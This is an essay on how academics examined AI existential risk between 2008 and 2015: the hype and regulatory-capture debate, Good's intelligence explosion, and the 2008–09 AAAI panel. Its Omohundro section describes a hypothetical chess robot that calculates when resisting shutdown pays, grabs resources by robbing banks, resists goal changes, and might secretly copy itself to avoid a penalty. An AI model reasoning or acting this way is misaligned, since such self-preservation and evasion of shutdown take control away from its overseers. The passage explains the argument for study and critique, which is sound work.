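# Academic scrutiny of AI existential risk, 2008 to 2015, and its independence from industry

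## The dispute and what independence from commerce would mean

Between 2008 and 2015, academic researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to examine, as a profession, the claim that advanced AI could escape human control. In 2008 their main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field, and the panel was largely sceptical. In January 2015 a group of researchers, philosophers and company founders met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and an open letter on research into safe and beneficial AI appeared the same month. People now cite these events in a dispute over whether talk of AI catastrophe is advertising or lobbying by AI companies. Some hold that it is, and others answer that scholars were worried before most of those companies existed.

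### The hype claim since 2023

According to the hype claim, warnings of AI catastrophe serve AI companies by advertising their products or by shaping regulation in their favour. The claim spread in 2023. That March, Elon Musk and other executives joined a call for a moratorium on new language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In May, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These are the best-known "frontier labs", the companies that build the most capable general AI models. More than a hundred professors of AI also signed, but the press wrote mostly about the executives, and commentators soon suspected that the motive was public relations or a wish to steer regulation.

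One of the fuller versions comes from Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making. He starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more evidence. He argues that AI companies do something new by talking up an enormous future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the makers of the technology can control it. By his account, the law they had to fear in 2023 was the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation.

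People with quite different politics make a similar charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was “running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering” (reported in Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe regulatory capture as industry co-opting the rules so that private welfare comes before public welfare. The charge came back in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accused the executives of having “engineered a slow-motion panic” just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

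The usual reply is that the worry is older than the companies. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes three claims critics make: that fear advertises the product, that it distracts from present harms, and that it leads to rules which keep smaller competitors out. He thinks all three are false. His evidence includes a 62-page record, dated 27 October 2013, of a discussion between Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about strategy on AI risk. Amodei now runs Anthropic, but Alexander writes that in 2013 Amodei had no job in the technology industry and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

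A document from 2013 is strong evidence against the version of the hype claim in which companies invented the fear, but it counts for very little against the version in which they exploited an existing fear, which is what several critics say happened. Kayser-Bril thinks it likelier that executives noticed the power of the story and pushed it than that they agreed on it in a secret meeting. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry has set the terms of debate, and also traces the idea of murderous machines to Samuel Butler in 1872 and Karel Čapek's robot play of 1920. Showing that the warnings are sincere doesn't settle much either. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, grants that the people in the labs believe their own warnings but doesn't see that as a reason for anyone else to believe them.

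Kayser-Bril makes one claim that can be checked against the historical record, which is that until a few years ago policymakers used "AI risks" to mean proven harms. He cites American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021, none of which list the collapse of society as a risk. Even if he is right about governments, researchers may have been discussing other kinds of risk at the time.

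Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested the distraction argument more formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restating it as a chain of premises. According to the argument, talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies' and legislators' attention towards the future, and so distracts from present harms. They found no evidence that such talk increases investment, and suggest that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit that organised the Puerto Rico conference and is still active in the dispute. FLI also drafted the 2023 moratorium letter, from which The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* dates the industry's tactic.

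### The terms, and Good's argument of 1965

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The second category includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable tyranny. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for extinction because the AI debate is mostly about extinction. The wider definition fits the older record better, because people then often spoke of losing control without saying whether anyone would die.

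Superintelligence is machine intelligence far better than humans at nearly all mental work. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, contrasts such narrow systems with one that would outdo people in pursuing virtually every goal. Human-level machine intelligence is a lower standard, met by AI that can do most human work at least as well as people.

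The argument that leads from clever machines to lost control goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper of 1965. It runs as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
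3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. After the first such machine people would never have to invent anything again, with one proviso: it must be “docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control”, as Good put it.

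The argument depends mostly on its third step. A machine might be able to improve on its own design, but that does not establish how fast the improvements would come or whether each would be harder to find than the last, yet Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. The fourth step introduces the danger through its proviso that the machine be docile. Good gave no reason in the passage to expect that it would not be, though later writers tried to give one.

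Good supported building advanced AI, and the abstract of his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quoted this forecast, which proved wrong, in *Technological Singularity*. When the paper appeared, Good held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

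Three later figures made the idea widely known. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and end the human era. He called this change the Singularity, now the popular name for the point at which smarter-than-human machines make the future unpredictable. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could produce things that copy themselves and get out of control. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looked forward to smarter-than-human machines as a source of long life and wealth.

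Joy and Kurzweil already complicate any simple account of commerce's role. Joy worked in industry, and Playtech's *Teama că AI-ul ar putea scăpa de sub control nu este nouă* summarises part of his complaint as being that competition and profit drive companies on before anyone understands the risks. Kurzweil, the optimist, had business ties too. According to Pueyo, he brought major corporations together around an agenda of radical technological change and held that free markets give the best chance of AI that suits human interests. Around 2005, then, there was corporate support for optimistic discussion of superintelligence rather than for warnings about it.

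### A timeline, 2008 to 2015

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the AAAI, convenes the AAAI panel |
| February 2009 | Panel members meet in private at Asilomar, California |
| August 2009 | The panel's two chairs publish an interim report |
| 2010 | DeepMind, an AI company, starts in London |
| 2012–13 | A survey asks AI experts when they expect human-level machine intelligence |
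| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 2014 | FLI begins work; the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI holds the Puerto Rico conference, with help from DeepMind's three founders |
| January 2015 | FLI makes the open letter public |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce the organisation |

Industry was already involved before December 2015. Horvitz, a Microsoft employee, appears in the first row of the table, and DeepMind's founders were in business for well over half of the period. But people outside the panel were already discussing the subject when Horvitz raised it. He told a reporter that the society would sooner or later have had to make some statement, “given the rising voice of the technorati” (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, The New York Times, 2009).

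### Four questions in one

Part of the trouble is that "independent of commerce" can mean at least four things. It can refer to who first made the argument, who paid for the work on it, who employed the people who judged it, or whose interests the judgment served. An argument can be independent in one of these senses but not in the others.

Suppose a retired schoolteacher publishes an argument that a common type of dam will fail after fifty years. A man who made his fortune in shipping reads it and pays for a committee to review it. Every engineer on the committee works for a dam builder, since hardly anyone else knows the subject. They find the argument sound. Parliament then passes an inspection rule so expensive that only the two largest builders can meet it, and their smaller competitors close.

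The argument and its funding came from outside the industry, but the judges came from inside it. Their judgment benefited the two largest builders and hurt the small ones. A journalist who asks only about the schoolteacher will call the warning independent, and one who asks only who profited will call it a racket, but answering either question doesn't establish whether the dams will hold.

If the same engineers had reported that the dams were safe, their employers would still have had an interest in the answer, but it would have favoured reassurance. People arguing about AI often forget this. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the danger of an AI takeover overblown and, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), names capture and centralised control of AI as the biggest danger. Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth three billion dollars. If a salary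 or shareholding is a reason to discount a warning, it is also a reason to discount a denial, and this applies as much to a sceptical panel chaired by someone from Microsoft as to an anxious conference attended by DeepMind's founders.

Past employment also complicates the question. Alexander counts Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the field's highest prize for his work on deep learning, among the experts with no tie to a big AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. He had no employer to please when he spoke, but he had formed his views at least partly while working for a company. Whether he counts as independent depends on whether the concern is that a salary influences what people say or what they believe.

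People can also serve commercial interests without intending to. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, argues that people who were "nominally independent" of the AI companies gave them free publicity by insisting that world-changing machines were close. Most of them wanted to slow the companies down. If he is right, a judgment can be independent on the first three questions and still serve commerce on the fourth.

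### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

There are three competing accounts of how concern about AI existential risk developed. The first is that AI companies created it. The second is that it arose elsewhere and AI companies took it up later. The third is that rich individuals, whose money came from technology businesses other than AI companies, made a marginal idea respectable. The record from 2008 to 2015 should look different depending on which account is correct.

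| Question | AI companies created the concern | It arose elsewhere; companies joined later | Outside technology wealth carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first made the argument? | Company staff, or writers on company pay | People in universities, in non-profits or on their own, in print before any company took part | Possibly anyone, but few listen until a donor takes it up |
| Who paid? | Company budgets, from the start | Universities, public funders and small gifts; company money late | A few private fortunes, early, covering a large share of the cost |
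| Who employed the judges? | Mostly companies, with their staff more alarmed than academics | Mostly universities, with company staff arriving later and no more alarmed than others | Universities and new institutes whose salaries depend on donors |
| Whose interests did the judgment serve? | The companies': warnings cluster around products, share sales and draft laws | No company's in any obvious way; firms at first ignore or resent the warnings | The donors' causes and standing, and their profits if they also own AI shares |

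The first hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the dates if "AI companies" means today's frontier labs, since none of them existed in 2008. It remains possible if the phrase includes Microsoft or Google, which had large AI research groups and much to gain from public interest in the field. The second and third hypotheses can both be true, because an argument can begin in a university and still gain its audience through a donor's money. The disagreement between them is about what would have happened without that money.

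Many observations fit two of the three. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, the journalist Mark O'Connell (2026) recalls spending some months in the mid-2010s among people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity. Their figurehead was Bostrom, who ran a research institute at Oxford, and AI itself was still “basically an abstract notion”. One would expect this if the concern arose among academics. But O'Connell also calls them the Cassandras of Silicon Valley, says that many worked in AI, and met them in San Francisco as well as in Oxford, as one would expect if technology money and people were keeping the idea alive. Present-day evidence can also be read in two ways. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of doom forecasts, notes that the most extreme alarm often comes from the developers themselves. Some people take this as a reason to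 treat the danger seriously, and others as a sign that the companies want an excuse to slow their own ruinous spending.

Probability theory gives a plain rule for such cases. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only so far as it was more likely under the first than under the second:

*odds after the observation = odds before it × (probability of the observation under A ÷ probability of the observation under B)*

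An example with invented numbers shows how weakly Horvitz's chairmanship supports the view that companies created the concern (A) over the view that they joined it later (B). The two views start at even odds. If A is true, the chance that a company researcher would convene the society's panel is 60 per cent. If B is true, it might well be 50 per cent, because many senior AI researchers worked for companies and one of them could easily be president in a given year. The ratio is 1.2, which raises the probability of A from 50 to about 55 per cent. A ledger of company payments to the first authors, dated before they published, would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of such a ledger turning up were 30 per cent under A and 2 per cent under B, the ratio would be 15, and finding it would raise the probability of A from 50 to about 94 per cent.

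The gap between the figures is instructive, though nobody should take the figures themselves seriously. A job title changes the odds very little, whichever side brings it up. Dated payments can change them a great deal, and so can the order in which arguments and companies appeared. The hardest cases are donors who made their money elsewhere and then invested in AI companies, because a gift from such a donor fits the first and third hypotheses about equally well, and only the dates of the gift and the investment can help to tell them apart.

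## The AAAI panel of 2008–09: what a closed committee of experts concluded

Horvitz chaired the AAAI panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. They worked in three subgroups. David McAllester led the one on the pace of progress and the control of AI systems, Milind Tambe led the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz led the one on ethics and law. The members talked by email and telephone for several months before meeting privately at the Asilomar conference centre in February 2009.

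AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February, while The New York Times gives 25 February. AAAI's dates are more likely to be right because they appear in the caption of a group photograph and fell on a weekend, when more professors would have been free to attend. The caption names 19 people, which suggests that six members took part only remotely.

The panel gave a one-hour public briefing on 15 July 2009 at a large AI conference in Pasadena. The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists the two chairs as moderators and six members as speakers. The six included Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with loss of control. He may have been busy that week, but his own views turned out to be some way from the panel's summary, and someone else was left to present his subgroup's work.

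The panel's membership also affects how much weight its judgment deserves. Wallach and Allen (2009), specialists in machine ethics (the study of how to build machines that behave morally), looked through the list of members that summer. They noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from their field had taken part. Vinge, Joy, Kurzweil and Bostrom are not on the list either. The members were well placed to say what AI could do in 2009, but they were assessing other people's arguments without those people present.

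### The terms of reference

AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect that computers would reach human-level abilities or surpass human intelligence in various ways. The panel was to review and respond to fears that people could lose control of intelligent machines, and to consider the machines' social, economic, legal and ethical effects. It was also to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. As background, the panel's terms of reference cite Good on the intelligence explosion, Vinge on the singularity, films, and Isaac Asimov's stories, in which built-in laws are supposed to stop robots from harming people.

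Some of the wording in the panel's terms leans towards reassurance. The report was to cover "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", and calling a view an anxiety suggests that the problem lies with the person who holds it. But "potential realities" allows that the fears may be justified, and nothing in the terms ruled out an alarming answer. One blogger, in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009), had found the newspaper account of the meeting rather dull, but changed his mind when he read the terms on the society's website and was impressed that the panel was taking the subject seriously.

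### The interim report

The chairs published their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), in August 2009. They describe a group with "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about what AI would do for medicine, transport, education and science. They also report overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

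This scepticism is all expressed in one sentence, though it covers quite different ideas. Horvitz and Selman group Kurzweil's utopia with the robot rebellions of films as "radical" views because both often rely on the idea of machines escaping control. But an argument against one need not apply to the other. Someone may doubt that machines will ever design much better machines and still worry that a moderately capable system running a power grid will do something its builders never wanted.

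Despite their doubts, members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable. Testing a program means trying it on some cases, whereas verifying it means proving by logic that it will stay within stated limits in every case the proof covers. Engineers can do this for a lift by listing every state it can be in and showing that the doors never open between floors, but nobody can write such a list for a robot in a busy street. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo for the longer study he later started at Stanford, adds that the panel reviewed methods that resemble formal versions of Asimov's laws. One open problem he names is whether a machine could recognise that it knows too little to act and ask a person for help. He expected progress on such problems to be relevant to fears of losing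 control, which the panel's members had viewed sceptically.

Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of the forms it might take. Simple arithmetic shows why this was reasonable. If each generation of machines takes a year to design the next, and each is 50 per cent more capable than the last, ten generations multiply capability by almost 58. If the first gain is 50 per cent but each later gain is half the one before, capability never reaches two and a half times its starting level. If the gains stay at 50 per cent but each generation needs only half the time of the last, the endless series would fit into two years, barring physical limits. Machines improve on their own design in all three cases, but the outcomes range from a modest improvement to something like what Good described. Someone sceptical of "an intelligence explosion" might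 be rejecting only the last case, or all of them.

The subgroup on control also suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and drawing attention back to problems that people could act on sooner. This advice is hard to square with the request for research. Horvitz and Selman write that technical work would improve understanding of how likely an intelligence explosion is. It is reasonable to study something you think improbable, but the subgroup was proposing to tell the public that the likelihood was low before anyone had done that work.

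The interim report is more specific about nearer problems. Members saw promise in using AI to protect people's privacy, and in systems that can explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly back to a person. They worried about malicious software that would learn about its victims over a long period and then secretly do them serious harm. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but recommended work on defences before one came. Horvitz later called this "criminal AI" and imagined programs that would sharpen their skills by experimenting on people across all their devices, then steal from them. The legal discussion dealt with who should pay when an autonomous system does unexpected damage, for instance in choosing a medical treatment or a military target. Members also asked what it would mean for machines to show affection they do not have.

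Set against the terms of reference, the report leaves several gaps.

| Task in the terms of reference | What the interim report offers |
|---|---|
| The nature and timing of AI successes | Fields in which members expected benefits, but no dates |
| The prospect of human-level or greater abilities | Scepticism about an intelligence explosion; nothing on human-level machine intelligence as such |
| A response to fears of losing control | Scepticism, a call for research on verification, advice on reassuring the public |
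| The value of research guidelines and of constraints on autonomous systems | A mention of existing work on behavioural controls; no proposed rules |
| Social, economic, legal and ethical effects | Privacy, malicious use, liability, machines that imitate feeling; nothing on jobs |

The omission of jobs from Horvitz and Selman's text is odd, because panel members had discussed them. According to The New York Times, members thought it was a legitimate concern that technology would destroy a widening range of jobs, and discussed self-driving cars and service robots as examples. Horvitz and Selman offered only a summary of "several findings", so the absence of a topic or a dissenting view from their text is poor evidence that nobody raised it.

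### Asilomar in 1975 and in 2009

The panel met at Asilomar, where leading biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genetic material from one organism into another. Scientists had already halted certain experiments because of the possible hazards, and the 1975 meeting led to guidelines under which experiments could continue. Horvitz and Selman write that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and also for its symbolism. They admired the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975.

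The panelists did not want to take the comparison with the biologists further. The biologists had met after a moratorium, facing a fast series of discoveries that demanded an urgent response. But AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, which its own researchers openly found somewhat disappointing. Some members thought any urgency in 2009 was felt by non-experts, prompted by a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity Is Near*.

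In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman drew the contrast differently. He noted that recombinant DNA experiments had put researchers and the public at immediate risk, and that physical containment did much to reduce it. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but they would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars need autonomy too. Researchers have less reason to hurry without an immediate danger, but if AI is hard to contain, they have more reason to start early, because they cannot count on containing it once it has become dangerous.

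Horvitz had at least thought about containment in 2009. In its account of his views, the New York Times reported that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory. The interim report, published a few weeks later, contains no such proposal. The newspaper also spoke to Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who had organised the 1975 meeting. He advised scientists to engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food.

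### No votes, no probabilities and no final report

It is hard to know how much weight to give the panel's scepticism, because Horvitz and Selman report no votes or probabilities, and their usual word, "overall", fits very different spreads of opinion. To use invented numbers, all 25 members might have put the chance of a disastrous loss of control at 1 per cent, or 20 might have said 1 per cent and five 50 per cent. The chairs could in good faith have described either group as sceptical overall. In the second group, though, the average estimate would be almost 11 per cent, and a fifth of these leading researchers would think disaster as likely as not. That difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to spend money on prevention.

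They also give no time period for the judgment. An event that is very unlikely within ten years can be quite likely within a hundred, and a panel on "long-term futures" might have meant either period.

They also don't set out the reasoning, although they recommend sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort. People outside the profession who took the intelligence explosion seriously complained about this omission, and some suspected that the members had exchanged quick impressions rather than worked through the argument step by step. That suspicion is unproven. Members reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, and their months of correspondence may have held plenty of careful reasoning, but the public cannot check whether they did.

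The closest thing to a reason is the remark about AI's disappointing pace. Slow progress is a fair reason to expect powerful machines later rather than sooner, but it has little bearing on whether people could control them. It is also an unreliable guide to future progress, as the success of deep learning soon showed. In deep learning, programs made of many layers of simple connected units learn from large amounts of data. Selman later noted that researchers had not foreseen its success. Many had moved away from the approach altogether.

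The interim report was meant to be followed by a final one, which almost certainly never appeared. The New York Times expected a report before the end of 2009. The abstract of Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), a reprint of the chairs' text in Springer's book *Singularity Hypotheses*, still describes the final report as yet to come. In 2026, AAAI's page for the panel offered the chairs' report and the slides from the Pasadena briefing, but nothing later. The link on that page read "Report from the Panel Chairs", without the word "interim", so a visitor could easily mistake a provisional summary for the panel's final conclusions.

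Horvitz's 2014 memo may explain part of this. He wrote that he wanted a study that would run for a century because many of the topics would have been hard to deal with in a single setting. But a panel of this kind can finish its work. The society's next presidential panel on the future of AI research published a full report, AAAI (2025), and the society's staff ran a survey for it.

### Members who thought differently

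The most striking divergence comes from McAllester. A week after the newspaper story, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted a conversation with him in a blog post, *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009). According to Fortnow, McAllester would not commit to a date but said that the singularity could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected two milestones on the way. People would be able to converse easily with computers, and, in what he called the "AI chain reaction", a computer would turn itself into a better computer, which would do the same again.

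The chain reaction is the same idea as Good's intelligence explosion. So McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, fully expected one. The interim report could still be accurate, since one believer among 25 is compatible with overall scepticism, but readers can't tell from the word "overall" how strongly some members disagreed. Fortnow records what McAllester thought would happen and roughly when, but not whether he considered it dangerous.

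Fortnow himself disagreed with McAllester because he believed that human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond anything a machine can do. As he put it, people are more than Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer). He was not on the panel, but his case shows why counting sceptics can mislead. If he was right, the singularity would never come, whereas someone who had merely found progress disappointing had grounds only for expecting it late. Both would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, but they ought to react quite differently to a sudden advance.

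A reader's comment under the post showed how much depends on the definition of intelligence. The reader argued that if machine A can build machine B, then A can also simulate B and so do anything B can do. In that sense, no machine can build a more intelligent one. But the argument ignores time. A person could in principle count to a billion but would die before finishing, while a computer does it quickly. If "more intelligent" means able to solve a problem while the answer is still useful, the proof fails and an intelligence explosion is possible again. Members presumably had this sort of question in mind when they asked for a better definition.

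Tom Mitchell, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the meeting had changed his thinking. He had gone in very optimistic, believing that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. He came out wanting to be more outspoken "about these issues", particularly the amount of personal data that companies and others were collecting. That was the only issue he singled out, and the quotation leaves open whether he had changed his mind about Joy and Kurzweil, so it doesn't establish that he had come to fear superintelligence.

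Barbara Grosz, a member who is not among the 19 people in the photograph, later presented the findings with more room for disagreement. In her 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, she told AI researchers to examine their own community's "differences of opinion" about loss of control. She also listed among the findings "technical surprises" that might cause a jump in capabilities, with deep learning as the example. The interim report has no such passage, and Selman admitted that the field had not seen deep learning coming, so the panel is unlikely to have singled it out in 2009. Grosz was probably updating the findings as she retold them, which makes her slides weaker evidence about the panel than the chairs' text.

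### Press and critics

Ten days after the Pasadena briefing, The New York Times ran its story under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". It opened with researchers who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating limits on research. A photograph of a robot that can plug itself in carried the caption "Servant now, master later?" The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reprinted the story as "Oversmart robots have scientists worried".

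The headline fits the interim report badly, and it doesn't fit the article very well either. Further down, the reporter, John Markoff, wrote that the researchers generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence and thought that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off. They worried instead about criminals, unemployment and robots that can kill on their own. Markoff had no interim report to work from, because the chairs published it only in August. Someone who read the newspaper in July 2009 would have thought the profession was frightened, while someone who read the report a month later would have thought it was calm.

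Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, criticized the panel's advice on outreach as one of several attempts to calm the public. Another was Kurzweil's assurance that AI will share human values because it will become part of human beings. Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetime of children already born. He conceded that people might well keep control of them, but he feared what their owners might do. Owners could use the machines to put others out of work, spy on them or keep a dictator in power, and the rich could buy themselves better minds and then stop others from doing the same. On this view, the panel could be right about loss of control and still falsely reassure the public.

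The 2012 reprint carried two commentaries. The computer scientist Itamar Arel read the report as reflecting disappointment and frustration at the lack of a breakthrough in AI. He wrote that a breakthrough might nevertheless come in the not so distant future, and named deep learning as one promising line of work. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines are possible and to ask how long people would have before control became impossible. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove a historic mistake. Arel offered no probability either, but a modest one is enough for his argument, because he concludes that people should keep an open mind and prepare.

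Vinge wrote the other commentary, which is surprisingly mild. Although the panel had doubted his idea of the singularity, he wrote about points of agreement. He especially liked the emphasis on software and hardware that help people work together, which he considered the most important way to secure a good outcome. He added that nobody needed to be a lone voice on the singularity, since more and more people would join in, mostly for happy reasons.

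### Where the panel placed the source of the concern

Horvitz and Selman describe the fears they reviewed as those of lay people, popularised by science fiction and taken up by futurists. In later slides, Selman also places the source of the risk warnings outside the field of AI. Horvitz told The New York Times that technologists were replacing religion, with ideas that reminded him of the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. Horvitz was a Microsoft researcher with the presidency of a scientific society, a hand-picked committee and access to a national newspaper, and the committee he chaired recommended telling people that catastrophe was unlikely. This is evidence against the view that companies created the concern, at least if Microsoft is one of the companies. The evidence is only moderate, because reassurance can also be good for business.

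The idea had supporters in universities, including one on the panel, though most members rejected it. McAllester, who expected the chain reaction, led an academic computer science institute. The terms of reference also name Good and Vinge, who were both scientists. This makes it harder to accept the panel's account of where the idea came from as it stands, since the interim report gives the impression of scientists answering novelists and film-makers.

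The New York Times and AAAI's terms of reference both trace the idea from Good to Vinge, but they are not independent sources. When a blogger guessed in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* that Markoff had found Good on Wikipedia, Markoff replied that he had the history from his interview with Horvitz. Both accounts thus lead back to Horvitz, who commissioned the panel. He was probably right about Good, whose paper anyone can read, but the agreement between the newspaper and AAAI adds almost nothing to the evidence.

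Even if the concern came from outside AI research, the people raising it could still have had a business to promote. The New York Times noted that Kurzweil's technological utopia had captured imaginations in Silicon Valley, and that Singularity University had started offering courses that summer. Horvitz and Selman judged the beliefs of people like Kurzweil improbable. They did not report who was paying for the books, courses or research behind the warnings, and their terms of reference did not require them to.

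## Arguments in academic print, 2008 to 2014

Horvitz and Selman gave almost no reasons for their panel's scepticism. Between 2008 and 2014, a computer scientist, a researcher at a small non-profit and two philosophers published the main arguments for concern in conference proceedings, journals and books. Some of these arguments do not depend on an intelligence explosion, the idea the panel doubted most openly.

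### Omohundro's chess robot

The simplest argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who presented it in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle many kinds of task rather than one). Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a ten-page paper in the proceedings, argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its builders designed it very carefully. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his presentation, gives the reasoning roughly as follows:

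1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. It makes no difference what the goal is or what kind of program pursues it.
2. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and never be better off by their own standards.
3. A system that can change its own program would look for such faults and remove them. It would come to behave like the rational agent of economic theory, which picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability).
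4. With almost any goal, such an agent does better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources. It will therefore pursue these things unless something in its goal counts against doing so. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives".

Invented numbers can illustrate the fourth step. Suppose the robot values each win at one point and values nothing else. It will win 1,000 more games if it stays on, but the staff intend to switch it off after 10. Resisting them would succeed with probability *p* and use up time worth 5 games. The expected value of resisting is then 1,000*p* + 10(1 − *p*) − 5, compared with 10 for not resisting, so resisting is the better choice whenever *p* is above about half a per cent. This is true even if the robot doesn't fear death or dislike the staff. Omohundro (2013) pointed out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a goal defined only in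 terms of chess gives no negative weight to murder.

If the builders subtracted 2,000 points for resisting the staff, even resistance that was certain to succeed would be worth −1,005, so the robot would let the staff switch it off. Omohundro proposed a remedy of this kind. He wanted machines to have goals that include other people's welfare, and he wanted laws to restrain machines much as they restrain people. But the builders would still have to define "resisting", and a robot that had quietly copied itself to another computer the week before might incur no penalty.

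Omohundro reasoned in the same way about resources and goals. The chess robot could use money for chess books and tutors, and more computing power for its search, so it would have a reason to rob banks and break into computers. It would resist any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because the change would mean less chess. As exceptions, he allowed that a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and that a system in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its goals to make its threats credible.

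*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objected that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space it searches. The objection is right about ordinary chess programs, which compare board positions that do not represent the computer being unplugged. It is also a fair complaint about Omohundro's claim that his conclusions would hold for every system discussed at the conference once it became powerful enough. But his argument assumes a system with some ability to model the future effects of its actions, so the objection does not carry over to a robot whose model of the world includes its own off switch.

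The gap between the third step and the fourth is more serious. To be rational in the economist's sense, an agent only needs consistent preferences, and an agent that wants to be switched off can be as consistent as one that wants to win at chess. The expected utility theorem therefore doesn't establish that "almost any" goal leads to self-protection. Omohundro's case for that claim rests on examples, which are convincing for goals that take a long time and benefit from more resources, but less so for a modest goal such as playing one game and then stopping.

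### Yudkowsky on aims that go wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit in California that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky (2006) had written a full draft two years earlier.

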